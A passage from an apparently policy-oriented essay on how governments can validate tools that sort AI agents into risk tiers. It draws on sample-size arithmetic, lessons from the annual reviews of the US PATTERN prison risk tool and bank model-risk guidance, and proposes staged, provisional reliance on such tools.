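n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

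At these rates, the answer is about 860 agents per tier. Roughly 17 of those in the top tier and four in the lower tier would have an incident. For comparison, US agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, and most of the AI they listed was not agentic.

A longer study would need fewer agents. If every month were an independent trial, 72 agents per tier over a year would provide the same amount of data. The study would actually need more than 72 per tier, because an agent with a hidden flaw in January probably still has it in February, and agents that share a model may fail together.

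The next table shows how three common problems raise the number. It assumes the same underlying rates of 2% and 0.5%.

| Situation | Rates the study would see | Agents needed per tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tiers and complete reporting | 2% and 0.5% | 860 |
| Half of all incidents go unreported | 1% and 0.25% | 1,730 |
| One in five agents in each tier belongs in the other | 1.7% and 0.8% | 2,390 |
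| Strict controls on both tiers prevent 75% of incidents | 0.5% and 0.125% | 3,480 |

The third row shows how poor reliability affects a study. Misplaced agents make the two tiers look more alike, so detecting a real difference between them takes nearly three times as many agents.

#### Reporting is incomplete

Missing reports distort a comparison between tiers more when a smaller share of incidents is reported in one tier than in the other. Suppose agents in both tiers have incidents at the same rate, 1% a month, so the tier doesn't predict incidents. If the top tier requires full logs and incident reports, officials might hear about 80% of its incidents. If nobody watches the lower tier closely, they might hear about 20%. The recorded monthly rates would then be 0.8% and 0.2%, and the top tier would look four times as dangerous only because more of its incidents were reported.

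Public databases do not solve this. Tempest-Walters points out that they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they contain only events that somebody noticed and reported. They would miss a claimant who loses a week's money, assumes it was their own mistake and never appeals. Even official systems can miss AI's part in an incident. The Department of Veterans Affairs found that its patient safety records had no category for it.

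#### Good controls can make a good tier look useless

Tiers are meant to put stricter controls on more dangerous agents. If the controls work, those agents have fewer incidents, and the evidence that they were dangerous disappears. Suppose again that top-tier agents would have incidents at 2% a month without special controls and lower-tier agents at 0.5%, and that only the top tier gets the controls.

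| Share of top-tier incidents prevented | Top tier's recorded rate | Lower tier's recorded rate | How the top tier looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 0.5% | Four times as risky |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | Twice as risky |
| 75% | 0.5% | 0.5% | No different |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Safer |

From the figures in the third row, a minister might conclude that the tiers are pointless and remove the controls to save money. Incidents in the top tier would then quadruple. But the same figures would appear if the tiers were pointless and the controls did nothing. Assessors cannot distinguish these two situations from incident counts alone, however many agents the study includes.

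One solution is to measure the controls separately and correct for their effect. If tests with planted errors show that caseworkers and other controls stop 75% of incidents, a recorded rate of 0.5% implies a rate of 2% without them. But the result is sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the controls actually stopped 60% of incidents, the underlying rate would be 1.25%, and if they stopped 90%, it would be 5%.

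Another approach is to treat the tiers alike by applying the strict controls to a random sample of lower-tier agents and comparing them with the top tier. Removing controls from dangerous agents instead would be hard to defend. The comparison would also show whether the controls are worth extending to lower tiers. It would require a very large study (see the last row of the sample-size table), and it assumes that the controls work equally well on both groups of agents.

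The most practical option is probably to count agents' mistakes, including those a control catches. If the benefits agent proposes 200 suspensions a day, staff could learn within weeks how often its proposals are wrong. They would have to check a random sample of actions from agents in both tiers, because an agent without a reviewer leaves no rejected proposals to count. They would also need to sample many agents, because even thousands of actions by one agent reveal little about its tier. Data on everyday mistakes can only partly replace data on serious incidents, because an agent that often makes small mistakes is not necessarily the one that will suspend hundreds of payments in a night.

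## What should a tool have to show before officials rely on it?

Officials will have to decide whether to trust a tiering tool long before there have been enough agent failures to show whether its tiers predict harm, but they can test much else about it in the meantime. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers for agents and checkpoints for each stage of development, and acknowledges that the framework has not been validated. It lists healthcare as critical and scheduling as moderate, so an agent that books hospital appointments could go in either tier. A ministry could find such ambiguities by asking two people to rate the same agent.

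### Six tests, with pass marks fixed first

The ministry should write down what counts as a pass before anyone tests the tool. Otherwise, a tool that misses 12% of dangerous agents may start to look acceptable once the ministry has paid for it. The pass marks in this table are invented examples, and a ministry could relax them if even its lowest tier came with strong safeguards.

| Test | Example pass mark | What it can detect | What it misses |
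| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the questions against known harms | Every severe harm on the list can raise the tier | Missing questions, or questions with too little weight | Harms that nobody has recorded |
| Have independent assessors tier the same agents | When one assessor chooses the top tier, the other agrees at least 80% of the time | Vague questions and uneven evidence | Mistakes that all assessors make |
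| Run the tool on past incidents mixed with uneventful cases | At most 5% of severe-incident agents fall below the top tier, and at most 20% of uneventful ones land in it | Dangerous agents rated too low and harmless ones rated too high | New kinds of agent, and incidents nobody noticed |
| Let an applicant try to get a low tier by careful wording | No agent leaves the top tier | Loopholes in the questions | Lies and hidden documents |
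| Run the tool beside existing decisions, without effect | Staff finish 90% of assessments in two weeks | Missing information, delays and excessive workload | How people behave once the tier matters |
| Compare officials' decisions with and without the tool | Officials miss at least a third fewer dangerous agents | Whether the tool improves decisions | Habits that develop over years |

To test the tool, staff can collect known harms from incident reports, successful appeals and registers such as GovTech's, then write pairs of agent descriptions that differ in one fact. If the benefits agent gets the same tier with and without the power to suspend payments, the tool has a serious gap. Canada's questionnaire might have this gap, because it has few questions about permissions.

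**Independent assessors.** Each assessor should gather the evidence separately, because ready-made case summaries would hide any disagreement that comes from seeing different files.

**Past incidents.** A test on past incidents should use case files that describe each agent as it was before anything went wrong, and assessors should not know which cases ended badly. The test should leave out any incident that the tool's designers used to write the questions. It should include agents that had no incident, because a tool that put every agent in the top tier would catch every incident. But an agent with a clean record may have been lucky or well supervised, so experts should review each such agent that the tool puts in the top tier before they count that rating as an error.

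A test can make a tool look better than it is if dangerous agents are more common in the test than in actual use. Suppose a tool just meets both limits in a test with 60 incident cases and 60 uneventful ones. It puts 57 of the incident cases and 12 of the uneventful ones in the top tier, so 83% of its top-tier agents are dangerous. If only 20 of a government's 1,000 agents were dangerous, the same tool would put 19 of them in the top tier along with 196 others, so only about 9% of its top-tier agents would be dangerous. A top-tier rating would then be a good reason to look closely at an agent, but not enough to refuse it outright.

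The test also needs many incidents. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 5% of dangerous agents, the ministry would need 59 severe incidents with no misses, or 93 with one. With 20 incidents and no misses, it could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 14%. Most ministries would have to pool their cases with other agencies.

An applicant may be able to get a low tier through careful wording, without lying. The form could say that the benefits agent "supports case progression", describe its letters and its suspensions as the work of two separate agents, or answer "not known" wherever that scores fewer points. In a test of the tool, the person who plays the applicant should get a reward for a low tier and the use of a language model, because a real supplier could have one draft a hundred versions of the form and submit whichever scored lowest. If the wording changes the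 tier, the best fix is usually to ask for something staff can check, such as a list of the login's permissions.

The tool should first go through a trial of some months in which staff use it on real applications but hide the tiers from the officials who decide, so that it doesn't affect their decisions. The trial shows how much work the tool would create. If it put 40 of 100 agents in the top tier and each needed 15 staff days of outside assessment, the ministry would need 600 staff days a year, or about three full-time assessors. When the tool and the officials disagree, either could be wrong, so a separate panel should review those cases.

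A test can compare officials' decisions with and without the tool by giving some officials a set of case files with the tool's ratings and others the same files without them. The files should include agents that the tool rates wrongly. Suppose 50 of the agents need strict safeguards, and the tool rates 40 of those correctly and 10 too low.

| Agents that need strict safeguards | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool |
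| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 that the tool rates correctly | 9 | 2 |
| 10 that the tool rates too low | 3 | 8 |
| **All 50** | **12** | **10** |

The tool helps a little overall, but officials now miss most of the agents the tool misses, so it would fail the example pass mark. The ministry could repeat the test with officials who write down their own view before they see the rating.

### What annual checks found in a US prison tool

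US federal prisons have used PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, since January 2020. It adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and completed programmes, then rates each prisoner's risk of rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release as minimum, low, medium or high. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low can earn five extra days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, so a wrong rating can keep somebody in prison for longer.

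The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review the tool every year, validate it statistically, check it for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups, and publish the results. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, hired two outside consultants for this work in August 2020, seven months after prisons started using the tool.

The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the consultants soon found wrong point values for three items and one wrong cut-off. The data behind the tool also contained coding errors. For example, the developers had counted every day of work in prison industries as a separate completed work programme. The department postponed the statistical revalidation until it had corrected the tool.

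The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that 37 of 60 item weights changed when the consultants used corrected data. About 4% of prisoners crossed the threshold for the extra credit. The Bureau of Prisons corrected its scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people whose levels the scoring mistakes had affected.

The errors barely showed in standard accuracy figures. Reviewers measure PATTERN's accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The flawed version scored 0.77 to 0.79 across its four scales, and the corrected version 0.75 to 0.79. The consultants found the errors by reading the data, code and documents. A ministry that validated an agent tool only by its results could miss the same kind of mistake.

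The 2021 review also found that, for more than 20% of prisoners, the level staff had worked out by hand differed from the one a computer calculated from prison records. Staff had saved only the final level, so researchers had to obtain paper files to find out why. The discrepancies were more common in complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and programmes. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. Officials who rate agents should therefore keep the answer to every question. They should also let software read facts such as permissions directly from the agent's login, though they would still have to judge severity themselves.

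In April 2022 the Attorney General adopted the corrected version. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that he also raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the scales for general reoffending. He wanted more people to qualify for the extra credit and racial disparities in who qualified to shrink, while still protecting the public. The department said this policy change would not correct the tool's unequal predictions. At the same score, Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were less likely to reoffend than white prisoners, so the tool overstated their relative risk. The department consulted outside experts and campaign groups, but the problem remained in the next review.

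The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that the tool's risk levels separated people well. Among men, 9.6% of those at minimum risk reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium risk and 77.5% at high risk. But everyone in the study had left prison before the tool came into use, and the researchers calculated their scores afterwards. The result therefore resembles a test on past cases and does not show whether the tool has improved decisions.

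PATTERN is a useful model for checking an agent tool, but the evidence for an agent tool will come more slowly. PATTERN's reviewers had records of about 225,000 prison releases for building and first testing the corrected version, and nearly half of the people released reoffended. Nobody has a comparable set of records for agents.

The reviews also fell behind schedule despite a legal duty to do them. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page for them, *AG Reports on FSA*, listed no review of PATTERN newer than August 2024. A law on agent tools could make a tool's tiers advisory again whenever a review was late, which would give the agency that relies on the tiers a reason to finish the review.

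### Separate limits for tiers that are too low and too high

PATTERN also shows why one overall error rate is not enough. The table gives the 2023 review's results for general reoffending over three years, except for the last row, which is calculated from the review's other figures.

| Measure | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the ranking | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| Share of people who reoffended but had a lower-risk rating | 30% | 64% |
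| Share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | 29% | 11% |
| Share of all ratings that did not match the outcome | 29% | 27% |

The tool missed nearly two-thirds of the women who reoffended, but less than a third of the men who did. This difference doesn't show in the first and last rows, where the tool appears to work about equally well for both groups.

With agents, the two errors also harm different people. Claimants may lose their payments if a dangerous agent gets too low a tier, while too high a tier for a harmless agent wastes the ministry's staff time and may make claimants wait longer for a useful service. Suppose the first error costs £40,000 on average and the second £5,000. Two tools each rate 200 agents, of which 20 belong in the top tier.

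| | Tool A | Tool B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous agents rated too low | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other agents rated too high | 36 of 180 | 6 of 180 |
| Total errors | 37 | 16 |
| Total cost | £220,000 | £430,000 |

A ministry that chose by overall accuracy would wrongly pick Tool B, which makes fewer than half as many errors as the other tool but costs almost twice as much.

The ministry could instead set a limit on the total cost, but the estimates behind it would be rough, and a tool could miss dangerous agents and still meet the limit by sparing many harmless ones a review. Separate limits prevent this. The limit on high ratings also matters because reviewers will learn to expect nothing wrong if most top-tier agents are harmless, and may stop looking carefully.

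### Who should do the testing?

US bank regulators have long dealt with a similar problem, because banks rely on models built by their own staff or suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance in April 2026, describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their findings to have an effect.

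The regulators have not written rules for agent tools. Their guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, according to the OCC bulletin that introduced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026, Bulletin 2026-13). The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it would cover neither the benefits agent nor a questionnaire that rates the agent by adding up points. It is not binding on banks. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, and a ministry can borrow the guidance's principles in the meantime.

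None of the obvious candidates meets all three conditions for effective challenge:

- **The vendor** knows the tool best and should publish its own tests, but it wants to sell the tool and can choose flattering cases.
- **The agency** has the real applications and the officials, so it has to host the trial run and the comparison of decisions. It may also prefer a tool that gives its own agents low tiers.
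- **A government auditor** can demand documents and is independent of the agency, but often arrives after the tool is in use and may lack technical staff.
- **A public institute** could collect incidents from many agencies and keep some of them secret for testing, so that vendors could not design their tools around them. It would need a legal right to the data, and somebody would have to act on its findings.

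The work is probably best divided. The institute would run the tests that involve assessors, past incidents and careful wording. The agency would run the other tests as the institute designed them, and the auditor would check a sample of the results and whether the agency had acted on them. A small country without such an institute could use another country's cases after checking that the law and services were similar enough.

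The Federal Reserve's text says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. That is reasonable, since outsiders add little if they see only promotional material. But PATTERN's history is a good reason to bring in outsiders with full access. Two newcomers with access to the code found the errors after the tool had been through its developers, a public consultation and an expert committee.

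Independence is also a matter of degree. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) reports the first external validation of PATTERN. Labrecque and Hester had not built the tool, which is the most important separation, but the Justice Department, which owned it, paid them as consultants for its annual reviews. Publishing the data and methods would let people with no contract with the department check the results.

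Validation also has to continue after launch. The banking regulators describe monitoring whether a model still works as customers, products and data change, and comparing its outputs with what later happened. They add that this comparison helps to test a model that relies heavily on expert judgement, as most tiering tools do. For agents, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises in its separate November framework that a single validation may not be enough when updates or new prompts can change a system's behaviour. The ministry could track how often officials reject the tool's tier, how many incidents come from the lower tiers, and whether the share of agents in each tier suddenly shifts. It should repeat the tests when the questions change or a new kind of agent appears.

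### How reliance can widen in stages

The evidence a tool needs depends on how officials use it. An official can ignore a poor question on a checklist. But when the answers set a tier that automatically decides whether a caseworker must approve benefit suspensions, a poor question can cause people to lose their income.

| Stage | How officials use the tool | Evidence needed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
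| Checklist | They read the questions and answers but see no tier | The questions cover the known harms |
| Default recommendation | They see a suggested tier and can depart from it for a written reason | The tool has passed all six tests |
| Binding tier | The tier sets minimum duties, and only an outside assessor can lower it | At least a year of live use within both error limits, and a published review |

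Written reasons at the second stage are useful evidence. Suppose officials reject 30 of 100 recommendations, and a panel reviews those 30 cases without knowing who proposed which tier. If the panel sides with the officials in 24 of them, the tool is not ready for the third stage. If it sides with the tool in 24, binding tiers would probably improve decisions.

Binding tiers help when agencies rate their own systems, because an official under pressure cannot choose a lower tier before a deadline. But they are also harder to correct, so officials should always be free to add safeguards to a binding tier, and an agency should be able to appeal a tier it thinks is too high.

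A tool should also be able to move back a stage. If monitoring showed that it had exceeded either limit, its tiers would become recommendations again until somebody had repaired and retested it. Agents that already had strict duties would keep them until a new assessment, so that a fault in the tool did not leave claimants with less protection.

Canada's federal questionnaire is already at the last stage, since its levels determine which duties apply. The government could test it without suspending it by running the tests on completed assessments. Until the results were in, it could treat each level as a minimum.

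### Should officials wait for validation?

Agents are already in use, and the six tests could easily take a year. An official might reasonably object that a ministry waiting for a perfect tool will have none during that year, and that a mediocre questionnaire would at least make somebody ask whether the benefits agent can suspend payments.

The objection is right about delay, but it doesn't justify trusting an untested low tier. In a similar situation, the bank guidance generally calls for validation before a model's first use, but lets a bank with an urgent need start earlier if it pays more attention to the model's limitations, explains them to the people concerned, and applies controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

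For agents, the ministry could use an untested tool provisionally to add safeguards but never to remove them. Staff would first identify which safeguards the existing rules require, then apply the tool and keep whichever result is stricter.

| Existing rule for the agent | Untested tool's tier | Result during provisional use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker approves each suspension | Lowest | Approval stays |
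| Caseworker approves each suspension | Highest | Approval stays, and an outside assessor examines the agent |
| No special safeguards | Lowest | No change |
| No special safeguards | Highest | The ministry adds safeguards before the agent gets more permissions |

The third row is the weak point, because an agent whose risk both the rules and the tool underestimate gets no extra safeguards. A few permission rules would reduce that risk without any scoring. For example, no agent could stop a payment or change bank details without a person's approval, whatever its tier. The ministry can write and enforce such a rule in a week or two.

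Provisional use can also do harm. If an untested tool wrongly puts an emergency-payment agent in the top tier, people with no money for food may wait longer for help. Extra safeguards can also weaken protection elsewhere if they draw on the same staff. Suppose the tool rates a harmless agent as high-risk, and the ministry moves three of its seven suspension reviewers to that agent. The ministry would have followed the rule on paper, but the remaining four reviewers could no longer read every suspension properly. The rule therefore has to cover staff as well as written duties, and the ministry should fund new reviews with additional money or postpone the new agent.

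Provisional use should have an end date, perhaps 12 months after it begins, and every report should state that the tool is untested. If the tool had not passed testing by the end date, the ministry would keep the tool's questions as a checklist and stop showing the tiers. The safeguards the tool had added would stay until an assessor had examined each agent and decided whether it still needed them.
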